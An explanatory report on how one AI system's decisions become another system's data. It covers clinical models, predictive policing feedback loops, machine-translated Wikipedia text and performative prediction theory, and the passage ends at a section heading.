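# When one AI system's decisions become another AI system's data: tracing, measuring and stopping errors that spread

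## How one AI system's decisions become another system's data

Organisations use AI systems to set prices, order stock, guide medical treatment and write records. Each of those decisions changes something that somebody later measures, and the measurements become data for other AI systems, often built and run by a different organisation. An error in one system can therefore reach another even when no software connects them and no single owner can see both.

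For example, a model in a hospital's intensive care unit uses early blood tests and vital signs to predict which new patients will suffer acute kidney injury. It warns doctors about one patient, so they stop a drug that strains the kidneys and give fluids, and the patient goes home well. The hospital's records now include a patient with alarming early results and a good outcome. A year later, another team uses those records to build a model that predicts death. Because the records include many such patients, the new model underestimates the danger of these results when nobody responds to them. When a patient with the same results arrives on a ward that does not use the kidney model, the mortality model returns a reassuring score.

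Preventing one harm also prevents the deaths it would have caused, as the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains, and the medical record then reflects the changed relation between symptoms and outcome. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises a simulation on 130,000 critical care admissions in which a mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity (its ability to correctly identify patients who will survive) after a kidney model had been in use.

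### The vocabulary

Here, a model is a function fitted to past cases so that it returns a prediction for a new one. The past cases are its training data, and the recorded outcome of each case, such as whether a patient survived, is its label. Retraining means fitting the model again on newer data, usually because of distribution shift, which means that new cases no longer resemble the old ones.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, separates shifts with an outside cause, such as an ageing population, from shifts that a deployed model causes. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome or data it is about. The review also distinguishes a change in the mix of patients, while the link between symptoms and disease holds, from a change in the link itself. A triage system that alters who turns up changes the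 mix, whereas the link changed for the kidney patients. Monitoring the incoming data can reveal a new mix, but a changed link is harder to spot because the inputs may look the same while the outcomes differ.

A deployment is one AI system that one organisation uses for one purpose, so the same vendor's kidney model in two hospitals counts as two deployments. The upstream system makes a decision that changes the world, and the downstream system later reads the changed world as data. A shared variable is a measured quantity, such as a price, an order or a diagnosis code, that the upstream system changes and the downstream system reads. A chain is a path of influence from one system to others, and it is called a feedback loop if it returns to its start. The kidney model and the mortality model form a chain. If doctors begin to act on the mortality scores, and the hospital then retrains the kidney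 model on the resulting records, the chain becomes a feedback loop. An error cascade is an error that passes through two or more deployments, whether it grows or shrinks on the way.

Whether a decision feeds back into a system depends on how people use its outcome. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give the example of a lender that charges a risky applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This effect is one-way, but it becomes a loop when the recorded default is used again, for instance to retrain the lender's model. Such loops already exist in public services. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes a Mexican social-services system whose interventions change the household profiles it later receives, and a clinical system for keeping HIV patients in care, whose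 outreach becomes part of the histories used to train the next model. Pagan and colleagues found that loops can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or even reduce it, so a loop is not in itself a fault.

Their classification also helps identify which part of a dataset a decision changes. A decision can change who appears in the data, as when people with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them and the next training set contains mostly native speakers. It can change a measured feature, as when repaying a loan raises a credit score. It can also determine whether a case gets a label, since a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Pagan and colleagues considered a system that affects its own future data, but the same mechanisms can affect data used by other systems. When repaying one bank's loan raises a credit score, the new score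 is available to every other bank's model.

### Three routes into the downstream system

Changed data can reach a downstream system when its builders train it, when it acts, and when somebody evaluates it.

Scotland's health service provides a real example of the training route. It uses a risk score, SPARRA, that estimates each person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Version 3 went into use in 2012/13 and covers almost the whole population. Family doctors can see the scores and may intervene to help the patients ranked highest. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built version 4 from the records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018, when version 3 was already influencing care. If a risk factor raised version 3 scores and doctors responded with closer follow-up,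 that factor may look harmless in the training data for version 4. Version 4 would then underestimate the risk of the people whom the follow-up was protecting. Liley and colleagues present this as a potential hazard and planned the deployment to account for it. Such a distortion can also last for years if a model isn't refitted, and the service ran version 3 from 2013 to 2023 without refitting it.

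Errors can spread without any training when a system acts on data that another system has affected. A fixed rule that reads a price and places an order will respond to a distorted price just as it would to an accurate one. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. News that a model forecasts a $20 rise in the oil price prompts immediate buying, which drives the price past the forecast. Any trading system that follows the oil price then acts on the effects of that forecast, perhaps within seconds. Freezing a model, or training it only on carefully chosen data, does not prevent this.

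Evaluation is the easiest of these to overlook, because the model being tested may be good. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the hospital later compares predictions with outcomes. The model appears to have overestimated the risk, and the more effective the treatment was, the worse the model appears. Balcarcel and colleagues are writing about how a model affects its own evaluation, but the same comparison would make a second model look worse if the hospital were trialling it silently on those wards, since it too would have predicted a crisis that the treatment averted.

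The reverse can also happen. In another of their examples, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The cut-off for ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, is 10%, so these patients do not get it and they die. Their deaths make the prediction look accurate, and would make a competing model that had correctly given them better odds with treatment look wrong.

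### Neighbouring problems

In a wired software pipeline, one model's output goes straight into another as an input. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives a typical example, in which a company's model of which customers are likely to leave feeds a second model that ranks promotions. One organisation manages both models, and an engineer can follow the link through code and tables. A single product can contain both this kind of link and one that passes through the world. Liley and colleagues included the version 3 score among the component models of version 4, and that link is visible in the code. Version 3 could also affect version 4 through what family doctors did after looking at its scores, which the code doesn't record.

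Two systems can also fail together because they share a component. If two hospitals license the same defective model, both will miss the same kinds of patients, though neither has influenced the other. One way to distinguish this from a chain is to ask what would change if one system were switched off. The other hospital's errors would stay the same, whereas switching off the upstream system in a chain would change the downstream system's data. Systems can also both share a component and influence each other, as when two shops buy the same pricing software and each copy tracks the other shop's prices.

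Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants false or specially crafted examples in training data. Errors can also spread through a chain of AI systems without an attacker, and usually without false data. Every entry about the kidney patient is true. The test results were alarming, and the patient survived. Checks for tampering would correctly pass the record.

Model collapse is the best known of the related problems. It concerns generative models, which produce text or images, when their training data include the output of earlier generative models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, July 2024) reported that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects, in which the rare cases at the edges of the original data disappear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer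 occurs if generated data accumulate beside the real data instead of replacing them. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that, under certain standard assumptions, maximum likelihood estimation, a common way of fitting models, can avoid collapse even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. By contrast, *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% of generated data can halt progress. Some of this disagreement is over terms. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) found conflicting definitions in the literature, and a model that has stopped improving differs from one whose error grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) is closest to the subject of this report because it considers several models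 that train on one another's output. In its analysis, a model avoids collapse if every model that feeds it is linked, directly or through other models, to a stable source such as natural data, and a single feeder without such a link is enough to cause collapse. The hospital chain differs in that nothing in the records is synthetic. The patients and measurements are real, so advice to keep real data in the training set does not settle which of the real data to trust.

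### A weather forecast and a power price

These definitions are harder to apply when an AI weather forecast feeds an electricity trading model, which is a common arrangement. Insurance Journal's *AI Drives Weather Data Demand Surge for Europe’s Top Forecaster* (2025) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts became the first government forecaster to release an operational AI forecast in March 2025, and that energy companies own nearly half of the roughly 800 firms that license the centre's data. Yicai Global's *China’s Expanding Spot Market Puts Premium on Weather Forecasting* (September 2026) reports that the Chinese energy company Envision was using its own AI weather model at storage stations in four regions of China, while storage firms were building forecasts into their dispatch and trading systems.

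Suppose the forecast overestimates tomorrow's wind. A wind farm's trading model sells more power for tomorrow than the turbines will generate, and the price for tomorrow falls. The farm then has to cover the shortfall at the imbalance price, the charge for delivering less than it sold, and that price rises. Researchers have looked for this effect in market data. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) cites 2019 work by Goodarzi, Perera and Bunn on how errors in wind and solar forecasts relate to the imbalance volume and the spot price. Other deployments then use these prices, such as a battery operator's bidding model that acts on them the same afternoon, or a price-forecasting model that may train on them the next month.

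So the forecast error has passed through several deployments, which makes this case an error cascade. The cascade is a chain rather than a loop, because trades do not change the wind. A fall in the power price would not affect the observations in the European centre's archive, which come from ground sensors, balloons, buoys, aircraft and satellites. Balcarcel and colleagues use weather as their example of a system that predictions cannot disturb, and Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback loops are less prevalent in weather prediction than in medicine or product recommendation.

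The forecast reaches the trading model through an ordinary licensed data feed, which is a wire in the sense above. The error travels through the world only from the price onwards. Most real chains probably mix both kinds of link. The centre's archive also holds its own past forecasts alongside the observations, so a new weather model trained on those forecasts would learn partly from older models. That path back into forecasting would run through the archive, without involving the market.

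### Hidden feedback loops and undeclared consumers

Feedback loops between AI systems are easy to find in markets. One firm's trading model moves a price, a competitor's model uses that price to trade, and the first firm's model then uses the resulting price. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers about the maintenance work that quick machine-learning solutions create later, distinguishes two kinds of loop. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. In a hidden one, two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. The paper gives the example of a web page where one system picks the products and another picks the reviews, so changing either system alters what users click on in both. Its other example is a pair of stock-market prediction models at two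 investment companies, where "improvements (or, more scarily, bugs)" in one may influence how the other bids and buys.

Sculley and colleagues give the stock-market example in two sentences, without data. They were drawing on experience of running such systems, and some of their observations are less obvious than the loop itself. They warned that loops are harder to detect when models update infrequently, because the effects arrive gradually. They also pointed out that a correction can do damage. If an input signal has been wrong for a long time, the model that reads it has probably adjusted to the error, so an unannounced fix upstream makes the downstream model less accurate and can start an error cascade.

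Sculley and colleagues' other lasting idea is the undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's predictions without its owners' knowledge, typically by reading them from an unrestricted log or file. They observed that engineers under deadline pressure will use the most convenient signal available. This couples the two systems tightly, which makes any change to the original model risky and can create more hidden feedback loops. They recommended access restrictions and strict service-level agreements, which set out what the supplier of a signal promises its users. Both work only if the owner can refuse access, as a company can with its log files but not with the prices on its website, which a competitor's software can read.

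## Mapping which outputs reach which inputs

The owner of a public price or record usually can't find out which systems read it, so it makes sense to start with a system's inputs, which its owner can identify, and trace them back to their sources. The team that trained a mortality model on hospital records didn't know that a kidney model had shaped those records, but could probably have found out by asking the doctors who used the kidney model every day.

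### The procedure, and how each step fails

The team begins by listing every input the model reads and every label used to train or evaluate it. Teams tend to list only the columns of the final table, which leaves out the rules that decided which cases entered the table and whatever went into a score bought from a vendor. If the product is built on somebody else's language model, nobody outside the developer can finish the list. OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of their training data (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*).

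For each item on the list, the team then asks who or what writes it. It helps to separate who entered the value from what prompted the decision behind it, since a nurse may type an order that a model suggested. One column can also have several writers. A police database holds crimes that officers came across and crimes that residents phoned in, and only the first kind depends directly on where the officers were. This step fails when the record doesn't show its writer. *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (Haber, 2026) describes lawyers, doctors and analysts who draft professional documents with consumer chatbots, largely outside any institution's oversight. A hospital's register of approved software would not show that one of these chatbots wrote a patient summary.

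The third step is to estimate how many of the records an automated system has affected, and how long its influence takes to arrive. Records from before an upstream system went live are free of its influence, and its logs may show which later cases it scored. Where the data come through an intermediate source, the shares multiply. If half the articles on a website are machine-written, and the website supplies 60% of a model's training text, then at least 30% of the training text is machine-written. The delay is the time between the upstream decision and the point when the downstream system reads the result or retrains on it. It may be seconds for a trading rule and years for a hospital model.

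A system can touch a record without changing it. Scotland's SPARRA score, for example, alters a patient's record only if somebody acts on it. The share of records a system has touched is therefore an upper limit on the share it has changed directly, and it covers only the upstream systems the team has found.

The team looks for a path back by tracing its own outputs forward until they reach one of its inputs or can't be traced further. Tracing often stops at a dataset whose owner doesn't know who uses it. Baltimore, for example, publishes its crime records on an open website. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used 207,447 of them, and an insurer or a property website could download the same file without telling the city. Sculley and colleagues warned about such undeclared consumers. An audit of an AI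 supply chain can follow contracts but not anonymous downloads, so failing to find a path back is weak evidence that none exists. The team may learn more by asking likely users what data they use than by asking the owner.

Finally, the team ranks the paths by who would be harmed if the value were wrong and whether anybody would notice in time to undo it. The usual mistake is to rate each tool separately, which can make a path through several harmless-looking tools seem harmless too.

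### Police patrols and recorded crime

PredPol, one of the first commercial predictive policing systems in the United States, divides a city into squares 500 feet on a side and predicts the crime rate in each one for every shift. Police receive a map of the highest-risk squares and patrol them between calls. The model uses only the time, type and place of past incidents, and it borrows its mathematics from earthquake aftershocks. The predicted rate in square $r$ at time $t$ is

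$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t - t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the square's background rate and each $t_i$ is the time of a past incident there. The constant $\theta$ sets how much more crime the model predicts after an incident, and $\omega$ sets how quickly that effect fades. Any recorded incident raises the prediction, whether it was recorded because crime has gone up or because an officer happened to be there to see it.

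In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the effects of predictive policing by running an algorithm on the drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* describes the resulting cycle, in which extra patrols record more crime and the new records lead to more patrols.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the cycle with an urn of coloured balls. A city has two districts, A and B, and one officer. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from the urn decides which district the officer visits. The ball is then returned, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. The mix of colours therefore records the crimes found and sets the odds of each district being visited next.

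Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair plan would send 52.4% of patrols to B, because 11 is 52.4% of 21. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, B does receive about 52.4% of the first new balls. But once B holds 52.4% of all the balls it gets more visits as well as more crime per visit, so its share of new balls rises to 54.8%. In general, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

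$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

where $n$ is the number of balls a district already has and $\lambda$ is its crime rate. The difference between the districts enters once through the rates and again through the patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that the urn eventually sends every patrol to B. If the two crime rates are exactly equal, the urn settles on a random split that depends on its starting contents, and it never learns that the districts are the same.

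Those results assume that all records come from patrols. Ensign and colleagues then let residents report crimes too, in both districts, wherever the officer is. The long-run share of patrols going to A, written $x$, now solves

$$w_d(d_B - d_A)x^2 - \big(w_d(d_B - d_A) + w_r(r_A + r_B)\big)x + w_r r_A = 0$$

where $d$ is the rate at which officers discover crime in a district, $r$ is the rate at which residents report it, and $w_d$ and $w_r$ are the weights given to the two kinds of record. With equal weights and the same 10% and 11% rates, B ends up with 53.6% of patrols. That is still too many, but the error has shrunk from about 48 percentage points to about one. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot remove the distortion entirely, and in their simulation PredPol itself seemed to remain vulnerable even with many reports. For somebody drawing a map, though, the size of the reduction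 matters more, because it makes the writer of each record the most useful thing to know about a crime database.

Their remedy also depends on knowing whether each record came from an officer or a resident. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, the police discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B, which cancels the effect of the extra visits. They keep the crimes that residents report. In simulations of PredPol on Oakland data, this filter made the predictions fluctuate around the true ratio again, with no change to the software.

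The calculation wrongly assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate. Semsar and colleagues describe how Akpinar and others simulated crime in Bogotá with reporting rates that varied by district. The models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims were less likely to report, regardless of how much crime there was.

Semsar and colleagues' own simulation covered 300 days in Baltimore and compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which maps where past crime was densest. Both produced feedback. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its allocation between neighbourhoods grew more unequal in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings for a hot-spot map using one month of data and in three for a map using a year or more. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when trained on aggravated assaults, and mostly towards White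 ones when trained on all crimes. The simulation let patrols detect crime but not deter it, which removes one of the main ways a real loop could correct itself.

The work on runaway loops described so far is theory or simulation, but field studies have observed individual links, including the effect of police numbers on arrest records. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, found that larger US police forces make more arrests for low-level offences and fewer for serious crimes. UCLA Luskin's *Weisburst on Impact of Expanding Police Forces* (2021) reports 7 to 22 more low-level arrests for each added officer, based on a study of 242 cities.

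*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day officers received a map of twenty target boxes without knowing whether an algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. Arrests were about twice as high in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but total arrests in each division did not rise. Arrests per crime were no higher in the algorithm's boxes, which suggests that it had simply found places with more crime. The ethnic mix of those arrested did not differ detectably. The algorithm's input was burglaries and vehicle crimes, which are mostly reported by victims, so the extra arrests were not used to produce its next map. Brantingham and colleagues thought pessimism might be warranted for a system that used arrests or discretionary offences.

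The most direct evidence on deployed software comes from *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), which studied an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million people. In November 2019, its PredPol system added two kinds of burglary to its inputs, which moved the boxes it marked for patrol. Officers didn't notice the change, and the software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, and suggestive evidence indicated that they increased recorded traffic incidents. Because this system uses serious crimes as input, a successful patrol should lower its next prediction for that box. If a system used traffic incidents instead, patrols would probably raise its next prediction.

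The path may continue into other agencies. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that software across the United States was scoring people's risk of future crime, and that some of these scores appeared in sentencing reports. If a score counts previous arrests, a patrol map that makes a person's arrest more likely can also raise that person's score.

The evidence that one agency's model prompts another agency's action is firmer. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol system that scans licence-plate data and flags cars with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to pull over. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a 404 Media investigation into Border Patrol units that analyse financial activity and other data, then pass intelligence to local police who make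 the stops. A local force's records could then contain a stop that began with a federal model, with nothing in the entry to show it. It is unknown whether another model later trains on those stops, and the local force may be unable to find out.

### Text that one model writes and another reads

The same question of authorship arises on a larger scale with written text. Translation systems learn a language from examples, and small languages have few examples online. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's audit of the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, found that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated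 portions.

Google Translate and ChatGPT learn languages from text scraped off the internet, and Wikipedia is sometimes the largest online source for a language with few speakers (MIT Technology Review, 2025). A bad translation on Wikipedia can therefore become an example of correct usage for the next translation system. These figures show that machines have touched an unusually high share of articles, but they don't measure how much worse the next system becomes. That also depends on how much weight its developers give to Wikipedia and whether they filter it.

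Some errors are hard to filter because the sentences look fine. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors restricted a group of paid translators after finding that their AI translations had swapped sources and added paragraphs drawn from unrelated material. Editors can also delete bad text. MIT Technology Review reports that when Kenneth Wehr took charge of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he began by deleting almost everything in it. Deletion protects future readers of the site but doesn't remove the copies that developers have already scraped.

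Researchers can follow the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" more closely than other errors because it is nonsense. Snoswell and colleagues found it in 22 papers as of April 2025. They traced it to two-column papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*, where digitisation had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase appeared again in two papers from Iran, in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a different mistake. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

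To find out which models had learned the term, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy". The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it, but the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The team compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a large archive of scraped web pages, as the term's most likely route into the models.

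There is good evidence that the phrase passed from documents into models, but it is less certain that it passed from models into new papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* quotes the software engineer Alexander Magazinov, who speculated that an AI model had picked up the phrase from a 1959 article and put it into generated text, which a network of fraudulent authors then reused. But an author could also have got the phrase from a mistranslation or by copying an earlier paper, so its appearance in a new paper does not prove that a model produced it.

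The case also shows how poorly ordinary checks handle an error that has already been repeated. Peer reviewers at several journals let the phrase through. When Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about one paper, a spokesperson defended the wording as shorthand for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, although Elsevier later issued a correction. A keyword filter could now remove the phrase from training data, but it would also remove articles that explain the mistake. Such a filter would not work for a wrong number or an ordinary-looking false sentence, because neither contains a distinctive phrase to search for.

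### Five office tools in a clinic

Software for scheduling, note-taking and billing tends to escape this kind of scrutiny because regulators and buyers treat it as less risky than software that advises on treatment. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) challenged that view with a simulation of five connected AI tools in a primary care practice. The tools handled scheduling, documentation, coding (turning visit notes into the standard codes that determine payment), billing and referrals. The simulation ran 1,000 synthetic patients through them 100 times.

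The study introduced a Cascade Amplification Factor to describe how errors combine. It can be thought of as the error of the connected tools divided by the sum of the errors they would make separately. A factor of 1.0 means the connected tools' error equals that sum, and a higher factor means it is larger.

| Simulated arrangement | Factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding only | 0.503 | 0.458 to 0.540 |
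| Five tools, no feedback | 1.009 | 0.925 to 1.099 |
| Five tools, referrals feeding back into scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032 to 2.486 |

Two adjacent tools partly cancelled each other's errors, so adding up their separate errors would have overestimated the total. With five tools in a chain, the total was almost exactly the sum of the separate errors. One feedback loop more than doubled the factor, taking it well past 1.2, the threshold the study had set in advance for clinical relevance. With all five tools running, about 61% of the harm was to patients' care, mainly because patients missed treatment they should have received.

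How far this applies to a real clinic depends on the simulation's inputs. Some came from published evidence: a 2% inflation in the units that measure billed physician work, a shift of 8 percentage points towards more expensive visit codes, and a 28% error rate in triage. None of these measures how strongly a referral error disturbs the schedule, and the jump from 1.009 to 2.245 depends on that link. In the simplest loop, where a fixed fraction of each error returns on each pass, about 55% would have to return to produce such a jump. If only 10% returned, the factor would be 1.12, below the study's own threshold. The intervals come from repeated runs of the simulation, so they don't show whether real clinics have such a link or how strong it is.

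The study is more useful for deciding where to look than for estimating harm. It gives a reason to check whether referrals alter the schedule before spending months on the accuracy of each tool. A clinic should also look beyond its own software. Medical Economics (2026), discussing a report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, describes a developing "bot war" in healthcare administration that could inflate costs and provoke blunt cuts in reimbursement. Such cuts would feed back to the clinic by lowering its income, and a map of its five tools would not show this effect.

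### Which paths to measure first

The most urgent paths are loops in which a system's own actions determine what gets recorded and no independent record exists to correct it. Drug and traffic offences discovered on patrol are an example, and the consequences for the people stopped or arrested are serious. An easy first step for a police force is to separate officers' discoveries from residents' reports. If the forecasting system hardly uses the discoveries, the runaway loop in the urn model is a much smaller concern, though uneven reporting by residents would still need attention.

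Loops inside one organisation are also worth measuring early, even when the only evidence of harm is a single simulation. A clinic, for example, controls both its referral tool and its schedule, so it can change one and observe the effect on the other. Doing the same across a region would take years of cooperation from other organisations.

Mapping is urgent for small languages because machine text already makes up so much of the available writing, and each year of delay makes it harder to assemble a reliable sample of human writing for comparison. I would give nonsense phrases the lowest priority, despite the excellent detective work on "vegetative electron microscopy".

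## Working out whether a feedback loop settles or runs away

A clinic may know that its referral tool affects its schedule, but it can't tell from a map whether an error will fade or grow as it goes round the loop. That depends mainly on the loop gain, the size of the change that returns after one trip round the loop divided by the size of the original change. If a lender's model raises its predicted default rate by 1 percentage point, the lender raises interest rates to match, and the higher repayments push the actual default rate up by half a point, then the loop gain is 0.5.

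### Loop gain

In the simplest case, a model predicts a single number, $\theta$, and the mean outcome after deployment is $a + g\theta$. Here $a$ is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the prediction, and $g$ is the loop gain. Each retraining sets the next prediction equal to the latest mean outcome:

$$\theta_{t+1} = a + g\theta_t$$

If $g$ is between 0 and 1, the predictions settle at $a/(1-g)$, the only value that reproduces itself.

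For the lender, let $a$ be 6% and $g$ be 0.5. A model trained on old records predicts 6%, and 9% of borrowers default. The retrained model predicts 9%, and 10.5% default. Predictions and defaults both climb and level off at 12%. If a fault in another company's credit records then adds 1 point to $a$, the predictions settle at 14%, so the loop has doubled the error to 2 points. At a gain of 0.9, the same fault would grow to 10 points. A one-off error shrinks by the factor $g$ on each trip around the loop and eventually disappears.

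| Loop gain | Behaviour | Final effect of a lasting error of 1 | Retrainings until 99% of a one-off error has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | Settles slowly | 10 | 44 |
| 1.2 | Runs away | No limit | Never |
| −0.5 | Swings, then settles | 0.67 | 7 |
| −0.9 | Swings for a long time, then settles | 0.53 | 44 |
| −1.2 | Swings ever wider | No limit | Never |

A negative gain means the outcome moves against the prediction. For example, when a navigation app predicts congestion on a road, drivers avoid the road and the congestion doesn't form. Negative gain reduces a lasting error, but it also makes successive models overshoot in opposite directions. If the gain is below −1, each overshoot is larger than the last.

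A high gain is also hard to notice because the loop moves slowly. If a lender retrained every month with a gain of 0.9, a one-off error would take almost four years to fade, and in the meantime the drift would look like an ordinary economic trend.

Comparing predictions with outcomes does not reveal a loop that has settled. The lender predicts a default rate of 12% and the actual rate is 12%, but those figures don't show that half of the defaults depend on the predictions.

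### The general theory

Real models have many parameters, and they can change every part of the data rather than just a mean. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, built a theory for this general case. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that the world produces once somebody deploys a model with parameters $\theta$, and call the function $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution map. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a case $z$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

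$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. In symbols,

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(z;\theta) \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

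Stability is much easier to check than optimality, because the test for stability compares models on the same data, while the test for optimality lets the data change with each model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an organisation can confirm a model is stable by refitting it on the data it produced. To confirm that the model is optimal, the organisation would have to know how well every alternative would have done on the data that alternative would have produced.

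Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change in the data per unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the data by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the cases to turn one dataset into the other.
- Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.
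- Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is the least curvature the loss can have. If the loss is a bowl with the best fit at the bottom, a large $\gamma$ means steep sides, and a small disturbance barely moves the bottom.

Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Each applicant changes a feature by $\varepsilon$ times the weight the model gives it, so $\varepsilon$ is larger when the feature is easier to change.

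Writing $G(\theta)$ for the model that results from retraining on the data produced by $\theta$, they proved that

$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\, \|\theta - \theta'\|$$

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, repeated retraining therefore converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

The proof compares two models. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the models. Smoothness then limits the difference in the slope of the loss to $\beta$ times that amount. Each new fit minimizes its own loss, so the slope there is zero. Because the loss has a curvature of at least $\gamma$, a difference in slope can move the minimum by no more than that difference divided by $\gamma$. The new fits are therefore at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as far apart as the old ones. If this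 ratio is below 1, every retraining brings any two models closer together, and by the Banach fixed-point theorem they converge to the same point.

With squared error and a single predicted number, $\beta/\gamma$ is 1 and the sensitivity is $|g|$, so the ratio is the absolute value of the loop gain. In larger models, the ratio is a worst case, so the loop is guaranteed to settle if the ratio is below 1 but may still settle if it is above 1.

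Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In one counterexample, the loss is a straight line and the model's parameter must lie between −1 and 1. Any slope in the loss, however slight, puts the best fit at one end of that range. The data then change in response to the model and reverse the slope, so retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the response.

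In another, no single stable model exists because every outcome switches abruptly from 1 to 0 when the prediction reaches one half. This could describe a ward of similar patients whose doctors give a fully effective treatment whenever the predicted risk is at least 50%. A high prediction leads to treatment and nobody falls ill, so the next model predicts no risk. The doctors then stop treating, everybody falls ill, and the model after that predicts certain illness.

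Once the ratio passes 1, a stable model can be hard to find even if the response is smooth. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the problem becomes PPAD-complete as soon as this happens, even with squared error and a linear response. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists do not expect an efficient algorithm. The result concerns worst cases, in which a model has many parameters confined to a fixed range. The lender with one number could find its stable value by algebra.

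Regularisation can force the ratio below 1 by adding a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero and so adds curvature to the loss. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the equilibria that mattered. In the one-number case with a gain of 1.2, adding a penalty with half the curvature of the original loss lowers the gain of the retraining loop to 0.8, and predictions settle at $3.33a$. But the mean outcome is then $5a$, so the model no longer runs away but permanently underestimates the outcome by a third.

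### A stable model may not be a good one

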